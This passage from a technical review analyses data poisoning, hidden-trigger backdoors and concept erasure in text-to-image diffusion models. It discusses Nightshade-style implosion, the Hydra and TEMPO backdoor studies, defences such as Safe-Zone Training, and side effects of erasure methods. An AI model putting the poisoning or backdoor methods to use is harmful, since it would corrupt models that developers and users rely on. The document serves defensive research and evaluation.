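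A set of four pairs shows how the formula works. Two captions mention dogs and two mention cats, each with the right photograph, and distances are 0 within a kind of animal and 1 between kinds. AD is then 0. Now replace one dog photograph with a cat. One pair in four is mismatched, so the feature term is 0.25. The altered pair also disagrees with the other three. Its caption matches the remaining dog caption, but the images differ, and its image matches both cat pictures, but the captions differ. The formula counts each combination in both orders, so the structure term is 6/16, or 0.375, and

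AD = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.275

Ding and colleagues proved that AD can rise with the number of poisoned concepts. The proof uses the same all-or-nothing distances. Every concept has n pairs, the attacker replaces m of them in each of P concepts, and each poisoned concept has a different destination concept. In their extended version, the lower bound is

AD ≥ α · m · P / N + 4 · (1 − α) · m · (n − m) · P / N²

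Both terms grow with P as long as some correct pairs remain in each concept (m < n).

The theorem shows less about the effect of variety than it seems to, because m is fixed, so the total amount of poison, m · P, grows with the number of poisoned concepts, P. Suppose 50,000 pairs cover 1,000 concepts with 50 pairs each, and the attacker replaces 4,000 pairs. Poisoning 40 pairs in each of 100 concepts gives a first term of 0.064 and a second of about 0.00001. Poisoning four pairs in each of the 1,000 concepts keeps the first term at 0.064 and raises the second to about 0.00006. By this measure, the number of poisoned concepts hardly matters once the total amount of poison is fixed.

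Ding and colleagues conjecture that a high AD breaks the model because, beyond some level of difficulty, the network can no longer learn all the conflicting matches. They propose that it then maps each caption to a weighted average of many images, which has little recognisable content.

Mislabelled data alone would not produce meaningless pictures or harm untargeted classes. Those failures would occur only if the network also failed to learn the data properly. If some "apple" captions come with apples and others with hats, a network that learned the data perfectly would draw a clear apple in some pictures and a clear hat in others. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, such a network would draw poisoned classes correctly five times in eight and leave the other classes unharmed. The conjecture describes one way that learning could fail, but Ding and colleagues cannot calculate the level at which the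 failure would begin, and they expect that level to differ between models.

The theory also doesn't include timesteps or distinguish layout from detail. If it is right, it explains implosion without assuming the damage to coarse features that Shan and colleagues proposed.

### How well the measure predicts damage

If every poisoned pair went from a perfect match to the greatest possible mismatch, the feature term would raise AD by 0.8 times the poisoned share. The structure term contributes little. For 100 concepts the limit is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, and for 500 it is 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The measured rises are smaller:

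| Poisoned concepts | Limit | Rise with dirty-label poison | Rise with clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| 250 | 0.160 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 500 | 0.320 | 0.151 | 0.024 |

With dirty-label poison, the rise in AD is 45% to 47% of the limit each time. It stays below the limit mainly because clean pairs already have an average distance of about 0.51, so mislabelled pairs can gain only about 0.47. For this attack, AD is almost exactly the clean value plus a constant times the poisoned share. Accuracy falls as AD rises, as Ding and colleagues report, but the amount of poison and the number of concepts rise along with AD, so the correlation does not show which of the three causes the fall.

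Comparing the two kinds of poison is a better test, and the measure fails it. Clean-label poison of 500 concepts gives an AD of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for dirty-label poison of 100 concepts, so the theory predicts slightly less damage. But accuracy over all 1,000 concepts was lower with the clean-label poison, at 0.566 compared with 0.654. Ding and colleagues warn against comparing AD between datasets, but both attacks used the same dataset.

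This is probably because they measured AD with CLIP. The alterations in clean-label poison target the model's own image encoder and have little effect on CLIP. Judging from the reported averages, a clean-label pair has a distance of about 0.60, slightly above the 0.51 of a clean pair and far below the 0.99 of a mislabelled one. Measuring distances with the encoder the attack targets might fix this.

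The structure term also contradicted the theorem, which predicts that it rises with the number of poisoned concepts. It fell from 0.149 to 0.144 under dirty-label poison of 500 concepts and to 0.137 under clean-label poison. Ding and colleagues suggest that random attacks partly cancel each other out, and that poisoned pairs have simpler links between text and image than the varied clean pairs they replace. Overall AD rises only because the feature term outweighs this decline.

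AD depends only on the data, so it is also the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, although their losses differed greatly. A developer could use it to compare versions of one dataset under one kind of attack. It should not serve as a general damage score, and a low value does not show that a dataset is safe.

### Overlapping bleed-through

Bleed-through alone might explain most of the general damage. The distances and failure rates from Shan and colleagues' single-concept test allow a rough estimate. If an attacker poisons 100 of about 2,000 concepts at random, an untargeted concept will have an average of 0.9 poisoned concepts within a distance of 6 and another 2.6 between 6 and 9. Only about 3% of untargeted concepts will have none within 9.

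At 100 samples per concept, each poisoned neighbour in the nearer group adds a risk of about 0.69 that a picture fails, and each one in the farther group adds about 0.18. If each poisoned neighbour acts independently, and the number of neighbours varies by chance, the share of pictures that escape is roughly

e^−(0.9 × 0.69 + 2.6 × 0.18) = 0.34

So bleed-through alone could spoil two thirds of the pictures of untargeted concepts when 100 concepts are poisoned. That is more than the loss Ding and colleagues measured with their weaker dose of 40 samples. The estimate is crude, because two attacks that pull "turtle" toward different destinations might cancel out rather than add up, and some concepts have many more neighbours than others. Even so, the general failure of a model with hundreds of poisoned concepts is poor evidence that coarse features were damaged, because damage that spreads only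 through related meanings would look much the same.

Ding and colleagues show degraded images of a seashell and a balloon, and they describe both concepts as unrelated to any poisoned one. But they count concepts as unrelated when the distance between them is more than 4.8, and bleed-through reaches well beyond that distance, so it may still account for the damage to these two concepts.

The two explanations are hard to separate when an attacker chooses concepts at random, but an evaluator could choose related ones. Poisoning 100 kinds of animal, for example, would leave buildings and furniture far from every poisoned word. If pictures of buildings stayed intact, overlapping bleed-through would be the better explanation for implosion. If they broke down too, the cause would have to be something more general, and the evaluator could compare their layouts with those from a clean control. A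 second run with the same number of poisoned pairs, all for one animal, would separate the effect of the number of concepts from the effect of the number of pairs.

### Hundreds of hidden triggers in one model

A later experiment altered just as many concepts with little harm to the model overall. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, studied backdoors in openly shared models that several people modify in turn. Each backdoor in their method, Hydra, links a trigger word and an ordinary concept to something else.

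After eight simulated attackers inserted 500 such links into Stable Diffusion 1.5, the triggers worked about 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary prompts fell only from 95.9% to 93.4%, and FID rose from 18.7 to 20.1. Human raters put accuracy at 96.6%, compared with 100% for the clean model.

The researchers also ran Nightshade in the same set-up. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 80.8% with 50 poisoned concepts and 56.7% with 500, which supports the finding that many simultaneous attacks harm the whole model. But FID rose only to 21.6, whereas Shan and colleagues reported 47.4 for the same number of concepts in Stable Diffusion XL. FID doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so these pictures may have looked decent but shown the wrong things. Ding and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest the same, since about three quarters of its pictures still passed the aesthetic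 test with 500 poisoned concepts. The collapse into noise may happen only in some models or training set-ups.

Some of the Hydra numbers need checking. On ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary prompts was 62% with 50 altered pairs and 90% with 500, so more tampering apparently did less harm. The results for one rival attack are identical to the last digit on three datasets. Wang and colleagues set their pass mark at the 25th percentile of scores from clean pictures, so a quarter of such pictures should fail, yet the clean model passes 95.9%. The difference between Hydra and the other attacks on the main dataset is large enough that small errors would not change the broad contrast, but an independent replication would be more useful than the exact figures.

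Even if the numbers are correct, scraped poison could still be harmful. In scraped poison, the caption "a photo of a bird" is paired with a bird in some examples and a chandelier in others, so the network learns a compromise between the two. A backdoor adds a trigger to one of the two captions, so each image has its own caption and the network can learn both.

The backdoor attackers also control the training. They can add clean examples to protect ordinary prompts, change the text encoder, and test the model before releasing it. Someone who posts poisoned images online can do none of this and does not know what concepts other people are attacking. Protecting ordinary prompts took deliberate effort even in the Hydra experiments, where a simplified version of the method lowered accuracy on those prompts to 25% with only 50 altered pairs.

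Hydra shows that one network can hold hundreds of altered associations without imploding if someone designs them not to interfere with one another, so a large number of altered concepts is not enough to cause implosion. A more likely cause is conflicting associations for the same prompt, which uncoordinated attackers produce.

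## Which part of the model is damaged

Spillover has at least five possible causes, and several could act at once. Evaluators can rarely determine which ones are acting from scores for finished pictures, so they have to look at what happens inside the model and at which steps.

### Five possible causes

Shan and colleagues conjectured that poison distorts coarse features, such as the layouts and large shapes that many subjects share. If so, the errors should arise in the early denoising steps and affect concepts that look like the poisoned one, even if the words for them are unrelated.

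Shan and colleagues also wrote that mismatched pairs probably make it harder for the model to learn which words go with which images, and that this corrupts cross-attention. The network uses cross-attention at every step, so if this is the cause, errors should appear throughout generation, mainly in the content the prompt asks for.

A third possibility is that damage spreads between words with similar text embeddings, the vectors that the text encoder produces. Changing the model's response to "dog" would then also change its response to "wolf". If so, the damage should shrink as the distance between the vectors grows, and almost vanish for distant words.

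The extra training could also cause the damage, whatever the data contains. In that case, a control model trained on clean data would be damaged as much as the poisoned model.

Finally, the image decoder may fail when a damaged denoising network gives it unusual latents. In that case, a different decoder should recover a better picture from the same latents.

### Drift, text embeddings and the decoder

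General drift cannot explain implosion. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned their clean control on as many pairs as their poisoned models, and 90% of its pictures passed the CLIP test, compared with 34% of the worst poisoned model's pictures of untargeted concepts. The 90% does not prove that the control was free of drift, because they set the pass mark so that about that share would pass. Drift could still explain part of the much smaller loss after a single attack.

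Training a control on clean pairs for the same number of steps may also be an imperfect comparison, because poisoned pairs tend to have a higher loss and so may move the weights farther. A second control could have its weights changed randomly by the same amount as the poisoned model's.

The damage must be in the denoising network, because the text encoder stays fixed during training. The embeddings of "dog" and "wolf", for example, are exactly as close after the attack as before. Overlap between text embeddings determines which other words the damage reaches, which fits the results for single attacks, where damage fell steeply with distance from the attacked concept.

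Some damage also reaches words that are far from the poisoned one. A prompt naming the artist Michael Whelan failed after an attack on "fantasy art", and Shan and colleagues cite it to show that related prompts need not be close in text space. Web captions for fantasy pictures may often name such artists, so the poison could have acted on the name directly. The damage to "seashell" is harder to explain this way. Shan and colleagues describe the word as far from most other concepts in text space, yet its pictures were visibly worse after they poisoned 250 random nouns. This single example suggests that overlap is not the whole cause of implosion.

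The decoder stays fixed too, so poison cannot damage it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the failure must start before the decoder runs, because the denoising network's attention maps are already abnormal in the imploded model. The decoder may still make the result look worse, as Ding and colleagues suspect it does for the blocks of plain colour from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Swapping the decoders is an easy way to test this suspicion. According to Ding and colleagues, versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an image encoder but have different decoders, so either decoder should be able to decode the other model's latents. If the older decoder produces a recognisable object from a latent that the newer one turns into a block of colour, the newer decoder is at fault.

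### What attention maps can show

The main evidence that cross-attention is damaged comes from maps that show which parts of a picture respond to a word. After an attack on one concept, the map for that concept's word takes the shape of the concept the attack substitutes for it. When Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 200 samples, the map for "hat" showed a banana and the map for "handbag" showed a fork.

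As Ding and colleagues raised the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500, the outlines in the maps for two unpoisoned concepts, "seashell" and "balloon", faded into scattered noise. The same happened in a model they trained from scratch, and in their ImageNet model for the unpoisoned classes "collie" and "perfume".

Ding and colleagues also tried prompts with two objects, such as "a photo of dog wearing hat". In an imploded model, the attention maps for the two words were noisy and nearly identical. They conclude that cross-attention can no longer distinguish the words.

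That reading is reasonable, but the maps could also be a symptom of damage elsewhere. Each map depends on Q, which the network computes from the current state of the picture. If some other fault has left no dog in the picture, no region can match the word "dog", even if the cross-attention weights are sound. The maps also leave out V, the information each word adds to the picture, so they can look normal when that information is wrong.

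The maps also cannot show when the damage occurred, because Ding and colleagues averaged them over all 50 steps. The first ten steps contribute only a fifth of the average, so a map that is entirely noise must have been noisy in later steps too. But by then, the early steps may already have ruined the picture the network was working on.

Even in an unpoisoned model, these maps don't reliably show the effect of a single word. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made maps for "a puppy wearing a hat" at timestep 500. The map for the marker that opens every prompt was bright across much of the image, while the maps for "puppy" and "hat" were dim and blurred. The text encoder's own attention layers mix information between the words before it reaches the denoising network.

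They therefore devised a different measure, the semantic sensitivity map. It replaces the input vector of one token with that of a random token and records how much the predicted noise changes at each position:

S_n = E ‖e_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − e_θ(z_t, t, τ(y_n))‖²

Here y_n is the prompt y with token n replaced, and E is the average over random replacements. Summing the squares over the channels gives one value per position. The measure covers a word's full effect on the prediction, including its effect through V, and it works at a single timestep.

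An evaluator could test whether bad attention maps are a cause or a symptom by giving the poisoned model and a clean control the same photograph of a seashell, with the same added noise, at a series of timesteps. Because the inputs are identical, a difference between the models could not be the result of one of them working from an already ruined picture. If the poisoned model responded abnormally to "seashell" only at high timesteps, the fault would lie in the early steps of generation.

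The way these models generate pictures also makes faults in the response to words more visible. Guidance combines a prediction made with the prompt, e_c, and one made with an empty prompt, e_0:

e = e_0 + w · (e_c − e_0)

Ding and colleagues used w = 7.5, which multiplies an error that occurs only with the prompt by 7.5 but leaves an error that is the same with and without the prompt unchanged. Images generated with an empty prompt would help to distinguish the two kinds of error. If these images were as incoherent as those generated with prompts, the fault could not lie only in how the network matches words to images.

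### Where poison acts in textual inversion

Styborski and colleagues (ICCV 2025) directly measured the timesteps at which poison affects textual inversion, a method that teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs. The user invents a word, and training adjusts only that word's input vector, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The poison consisted of small changes to the pixels of the training photographs, and the researchers tested six kinds:

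- ADM+ and SDS+ raise the denoising loss on the photograph.
- ADM− and SDS− lower it.
- DA disrupts the sampling process.
- EA, the encoder attack, moves the photograph's latent toward that of an unrelated image.

They first measured the denoising loss on 1,000 ordinary images at 21 timesteps, with and without ADM+. The poison raised the loss at lower-middle timesteps but not at high ones. The gradient, which determines how strongly each training example changes the new word's vector, was large at those same lower-middle timesteps, roughly below 600, and close to zero near both ends of the range.

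The prompt makes a large difference to the network's prediction only at intermediate timesteps. Near timestep 0, the input contains hardly any trace of the noise, so the best prediction is close to zero whatever the prompt. Near timestep 1,000, the input is almost pure noise, and the network only has to return it. Poisons that work through the denoising loss are built with gradients of that loss, so lower-middle timesteps shape them most.

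Sensitivity maps showed that, before training, the new word already affected mainly the region of the object, at timesteps from about 300 to 700. After 500 training steps on poisoned photographs, it affected areas far beyond the object, and the maps were noisiest at lower-middle timesteps. Training on clean photographs reduced the error mostly inside the object's outline, while training on poisoned ones reduced it by the same proportion inside and outside.

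These findings led to a defence with three parts, which Styborski and colleagues call Safe-Zone Training. The user compresses the photographs as JPEGs to weaken the fine pixel changes, trains only at timesteps of 500 and above, and applies a loss mask, which ignores errors outside a slightly enlarged outline of the object. The table gives the similarity between generated pictures and the clean photographs, as measured by the image network DINOv2 (higher is better). The photographs come from CustomConcept101, a public collection for this kind of training:

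| Training | Clean | ADM+ | SDS+ | EA | ADM− | SDS− | DA | Average of the six poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Timesteps from 600 only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loss mask only | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| JPEG only | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
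| JPEG and timesteps from 600 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| JPEG and loss mask | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Full defence | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

With the full defence, training on poisoned photographs scores as well as undefended training on clean ones. The restriction to high timesteps contributes little to this, and JPEG compression and masking reach 0.45 without it. On its own, the restriction more than doubles the score against the two poisons that raise the loss, does almost nothing against the encoder attack, and lowers the score against the other three.

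### What this implies for the conjecture

There are several reasons not to treat the study as evidence against the conjecture about coarse features. It seems to conflict with the conjecture because, if poison acts mostly at lower-middle timesteps, it should spare the early steps, when the model settles the layout.

The encoder attack is the most similar of the six to Nightshade because both shift a picture's latent toward that of something else. Training at high timesteps raised the score for the encoder attack only from 0.10 to 0.12. Dirty-label poison is even less likely to fade at high noise, since a real photograph of a chandelier has the shape of a chandelier at every noise level.

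Training on only the noisier half of the timesteps was also enough to learn what an object looks like, despite the small gradients there. On a smaller set of clean photographs, five each of ten objects, training only at timesteps of 500 and above gave a similarity of 0.46, slightly better than the 0.44 from the full range. Training only below 500, where gradients are larger, gave 0.37.

The same error in the predicted noise distorts the model's estimate of the clean image far more at high timesteps than at low ones. This may also be why the prompt matters so much in the early steps of generation, even though the prompt changes the predicted noise only slightly.

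Textual inversion also cannot cause this kind of spillover, because it does not change the network's weights, so a prompt without the invented word produces the same picture as before. With Nightshade, the developer trains the denoising network itself, and the gradients of its weights do not necessarily follow the same pattern over timesteps as those of one word's vector.

An appendix to the study covers two methods that do train weights: Custom Diffusion and LoRA, which trains small additions to the denoising network's weights. These are the results for the ten objects, with the poisoned scores averaged over the six poisons:

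| Method | Clean, all timesteps | Poisoned, all timesteps | Clean, from 600 | Poisoned, from 600 | Poisoned, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| LoRA | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

When training updated the network's weights, restricting it to high timesteps improved results with clean photographs but worsened them with poisoned ones. The gap between clean and poisoned scores grew from 0.08 to 0.23 for LoRA and from 0.05 to 0.16 for Custom Diffusion. So poison can do considerable harm at high timesteps when the network's weights are being trained, which leaves the conjecture open.

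These scores measure only how well the model learned the new object, so they don't show whether other concepts suffered. They also come from tests in which every training photograph was poisoned. The Custom Diffusion tests left out that method's usual cropping and rescaling, and the poisons were almost harmless when those steps were included. The researchers made the poisons with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the poisons had little effect on textual inversion in Stable Diffusion XL, where the average score was 0.33 with poison and 0.35 without.

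### Faults limited to some of the steps

Backdoor experiments show that a fault can be confined to part of the generation process. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) trained small models that draw pictures from a fixed list of classes, such as types of road sign, and planted a backdoor that acts only within a chosen range of timesteps. The model is meant to behave like a clean one until generation reaches that range, and then it starts to move toward the attacker's image. The backdoor worked reliably for the chosen class, and classifiers trained on the resulting pictures learned the attacker's errors.

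The network can learn to limit the harm to certain timesteps because it receives the timestep as an input. But Aiken and colleagues built this limit into the training procedure. Poisoned images scraped for training carry no such limit, so the result shows that step-specific harm is possible, but not that it is likely in a model poisoned through its data.

In larger text-to-image models, some backdoors also leave traces at particular timesteps, even though their designers did not limit them to those steps. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the noise predicted at each timestep with the noise predicted at the next. The mean squared difference stayed stable throughout the run for ordinary prompts but jumped at certain stages when the prompt contained a trigger. Retraining the models only around the timesteps with jumps stopped an average of 98.5% of triggered prompts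 from producing the attacker's image, with a slight loss of quality.

An evaluator could make the same comparison for untargeted prompts in a poisoned model and its clean control. A jump would suggest damage, but a model without one could still be damaged. If the poison pushes "dog" toward a cat in the same way at every step, predictions at adjacent steps may agree even though both are wrong.

### Swapping models partway through

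The most direct test is to run the first k steps with the clean control and the remaining steps with the poisoned model, then repeat in the reverse order with the same prompt and seed. Both models use the same text encoder and decoder, so either can continue from the other's latent without conversion. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, that noise must also match.

Let S be the score for an untargeted concept, with C for the clean control and P for the poisoned model, in the order in which they run. The shares of the damage that come from the early and late steps are then

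early share = (S_CC − S_PC) / (S_CC − S_PP)

late share = (S_CC − S_CP) / (S_CC − S_PP)

In an invented example, the clean control scores 0.88 and the poisoned model scores 0.60. The run that starts with the poisoned model scores 0.66, so the early share is (0.88 − 0.66) / (0.88 − 0.60), or 79%. The run that ends with the poisoned model scores 0.84, so the late share is (0.88 − 0.84) / (0.88 − 0.60), or 14%. The shares need not add up to 100%, because later steps may repair an early error or make it worse.

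The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause | Poisoned model runs the early steps | Poisoned model runs the late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse features | Most of the damage, with bad layouts and shapes | Little damage |
| Cross-attention | Wrong or missing content | Damage wherever the prompt can still change the picture |
| Overlap between text embeddings | Damage to words near a poisoned one | Damage to the same words, if any |
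| General drift | No more damage than when a second clean control runs these steps | The same |
| Decoder | Failure if the final latent is unusual, and a better picture with another decoder | The same |

A large early share of the damage would not by itself prove the conjecture about coarse features, because damaged cross-attention would also do much of its harm in the early steps, when the prompt has most of its influence. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can swap only the cross-attention weights during those steps, running the clean control with the poisoned model's weights and the poisoned model with the clean ones. If the damage appears in the run with the poisoned cross-attention weights, those weights are the cause. If it appears in the run where the rest of the network is poisoned, and shows up as bad layouts, the conjecture gains support.

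Swapping can itself harm a picture, because the layers of each model were trained together and may not fit those of another. The evaluator should therefore make the same swaps between two clean controls and subtract any loss they cause. The evaluator should also try several values of k, since different properties settle at different steps, and start with a model that has many poisoned concepts, because after a single attack the average loss on distant concepts is so small that dividing by it would give meaningless shares.

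No published study seems to have swapped weights between a clean and a poisoned model to find which part is damaged. The test would need little new training, because the experiments on implosion already produced both kinds of model. It would also work on newer transformers, although those without separate cross-attention layers have no cross-attention weights to swap.

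## What else is lost when a concept is erased

Erasing a concept damages others that the model's owner meant to keep, even though the owner can target a single word, choose other concepts to protect, and check the result before release. This damage is easier to trace than spillover from poisoning because the owner knows which weights changed.

### Fine-tuning away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains a model to move away from whatever a chosen prompt describes. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the probabilities they want the edited model to have:

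P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

Here P(x) is the probability that the original model draws image x, P(c|x) is the probability that concept c describes that image, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A picture in Van Gogh's style has a high P(c|x) for "Van Gogh", so the edited model should rarely draw it. In terms of predicted noise, the goal becomes

e_target = e*(x_t, t) − η · (e*(x_t, c, t) − e*(x_t, t))

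L = E ‖e_θ(x_t, c, t) − e_target‖²

The predictions with a star come from a frozen copy of the original model, and e*(x_t, t) is its prediction for an empty prompt. The target is the guidance formula with the weight w replaced by a negative one, −η. At each training step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised image for the prompt c, so ESD needs no photographs. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image with and without the prompt, and training moves the edited model's prediction toward the target. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, with one image per step.

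Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 at some position without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the training target for that prompt is −0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. After a perfect erasure, it is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, so the prompt now pushes the image away from Van Gogh's style with the same strength that it used to push toward it.

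ESD's loss uses only the erased prompt. As *CRCE* (2025) points out, ESD takes no account of related or unrelated concepts, so nothing in the training protects Cézanne's style when Van Gogh's is erased.

How much else is lost depends heavily on which layers are fine-tuned. The ESD-x version fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers. In example pictures, erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x barely changed other artists' styles, while ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in those other styles. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also favors ESD-x, because ESD-u can significantly degrade the remaining concepts.

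This result resembles Shan and colleagues' claim that poisoning fantasy art would slightly degrade all artwork. It suggests that layers outside cross-attention contain style features that many artists share. Training on poisoned data normally changes those layers too. But the evidence is a set of pictures, and some features of a style, such as brushwork, are fine rather than coarse.

### Editing cross-attention directly

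Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces training with a calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute new versions of the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. For each matrix, they look for the W that minimises

Σ_erase ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_preserve ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The c_i are text vectors of concepts to erase, and the c_j are those of concepts to preserve. The desired output v_i is W_old c*, where c* is a replacement concept, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. Setting the derivative to zero gives

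W = (Σ_erase v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_preserve W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_erase c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_preserve c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space. To guarantee this, the method adds a preservation term for each axis of that space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes these together as a third term in the objective. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

A two-dimensional example shows how erasing one concept can damage a related concept that isn't on the preserve list. The original matrix, W_old, is the identity, so every concept keeps its own vector. The concept to erase is (1, 0), and its desired output is (0, 0). If the preserve list contains only an unrelated concept, (0, 1), the solution is W = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. This leaves (0, 1) unchanged but turns a related concept, (0.8, 0.6), into (0, 0.6).

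If the list contains the related concept as well, the preservation terms add up to [[0.64, 0.48], [0.48, 1.36]], and adding the erased concept's term raises the top left entry to 1.64. Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives W = [[0.32, 0.24], [0, 1]]:

| Concept | Original output | Only (0, 1) preserved | (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.32, 0) |
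| Related | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 1) |

The related vector is 0.8 times the erased one plus 0.6 times the unrelated one, so any matrix that removes the erased concept and keeps the unrelated one must turn the related concept into (0, 0.6). One matrix restores half of what the related concept lost, but it leaves the erased concept with 0.32 of its strength and gives the unrelated concept 0.24 of a feature it never had. No matrix can do better on all three concepts.

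Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, so requests to erase some and keep others are less likely to conflict. A matrix can satisfy every request exactly if no listed vector is a linear combination of the others. But if two vectors are nearly parallel, erasing one and keeping the other requires a large change along the small difference between them, which may also affect other words whose vectors lie in that direction.

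### Harm to related concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench around different kinds of relation. They erased "cat" and tested "tiger", erased Van Gogh and tested Cézanne, and erased one half of a familiar pair, such as "sun and moon", and tested the other. Each concept had more than ten prompts with ten pictures per prompt, and CLIP judged whether the pictures showed the right thing:

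| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Receler and AdvUnlearn extend ESD by training against prompts designed to bring the concept back. MACE uses masks that mark where the concept appears in an image.

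UCE harmed related concepts least, but it also left the erased object in 42% of the images generated from prompts for it, so part of its advantage comes from erasing less. However, MACE erased more than ESD did and preserved all three kinds of related concept at least as well, so erasing more does not always do more harm.

Erased concepts can sometimes return. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) describe a tension between preventing their return and limiting side effects in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*

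Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested related concepts and general quality separately. They erased 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly celebrities, artists and characters. For each one they took the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP and generated ten pictures per word. To measure general quality, they calculated FID for 30,000 ordinary photo captions. The results for the methods that change the model's weights were:

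| Method | Erased concept still appears | Closest words drawn correctly | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 59.2% | 13.2 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 13.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 14.2 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 14.5 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 15.2 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 15.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 32.6 |

After ESD, the model drew fewer than half as many related words correctly as before, but FID rose by only 1.3, so someone checking only FID would have missed most of the damage. Selective Amnesia harmed both related concepts and general quality.

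One of these erasures seems at first to support the conjecture about coarse features. After Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the share of "banana" prompts that produced a banana fell from 0.8 to 0.2 with ESD and to 0.1 with Receler. The model edited with MACE drew some bananas in the wrong colour. Moon and colleagues conclude that the models lost colour features along with the character.

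But with ESD the share for "yellow bird" fell only from 1.0 to 0.8, so the model had not lost yellow in general. Each figure comes from ten pictures, and the researchers chose the words for their closeness to "Pikachu" in CLIP's embedding space. Overlap between the word vectors could explain why the model lost bananas, even if its ability to produce colour was undamaged.

### Does similarity predict the harm?

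*I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026), the largest of these studies, found that similarity to the erased concept only weakly predicts which other concepts are damaged. The study separately erased 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene with each of three methods, producing 900 edited models, then tested each model on all 100 concepts in the same group.

None of the four similarity measures predicted the damage well across the three groups. In one of the better cases, the correlation was −0.278, so similarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in damage.

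The concepts most similar to the erased one were among the most damaged more often than chance would predict. With a fine-tuning method called SPARE, the scene most similar to the erased one was among the five most damaged in 56 cases out of 100, compared with about 5 by chance. When UCE erased the giant schnauzer, the four most similar breeds were the four most damaged. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, lost more of their CLIP score than the schnauzer did.

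These correlations would probably be weak even if similarity mattered a great deal, because all 100 concepts in a group are already fairly close to one another. The study therefore provides little evidence about concepts as different as a dog and a cathedral. The researchers also mistakenly used different seeds before and after erasure for people and scenes, which added noise. Still, an owner who protects only the few nearest words can miss some concepts that an edit will damage.

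Neighbouring concepts can also take on features of the replacement. When SPARE replaced "indoor ice skating rink" with "the moon", some hockey arenas and boxing rings began to look like moons. This is similar to the bleed-through caused by poisoning.

### Harm to unrelated concepts and picture quality

Evidence about unrelated concepts is less consistent. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn, without a preserve list. Average accuracy on the other nine objects was 78.2% before erasure, 79.8% after UCE and 63.2% after ESD-u. Since these objects have little in common, UCE appears able to remove one object without harming unrelated ones, while ESD-u harms them too.

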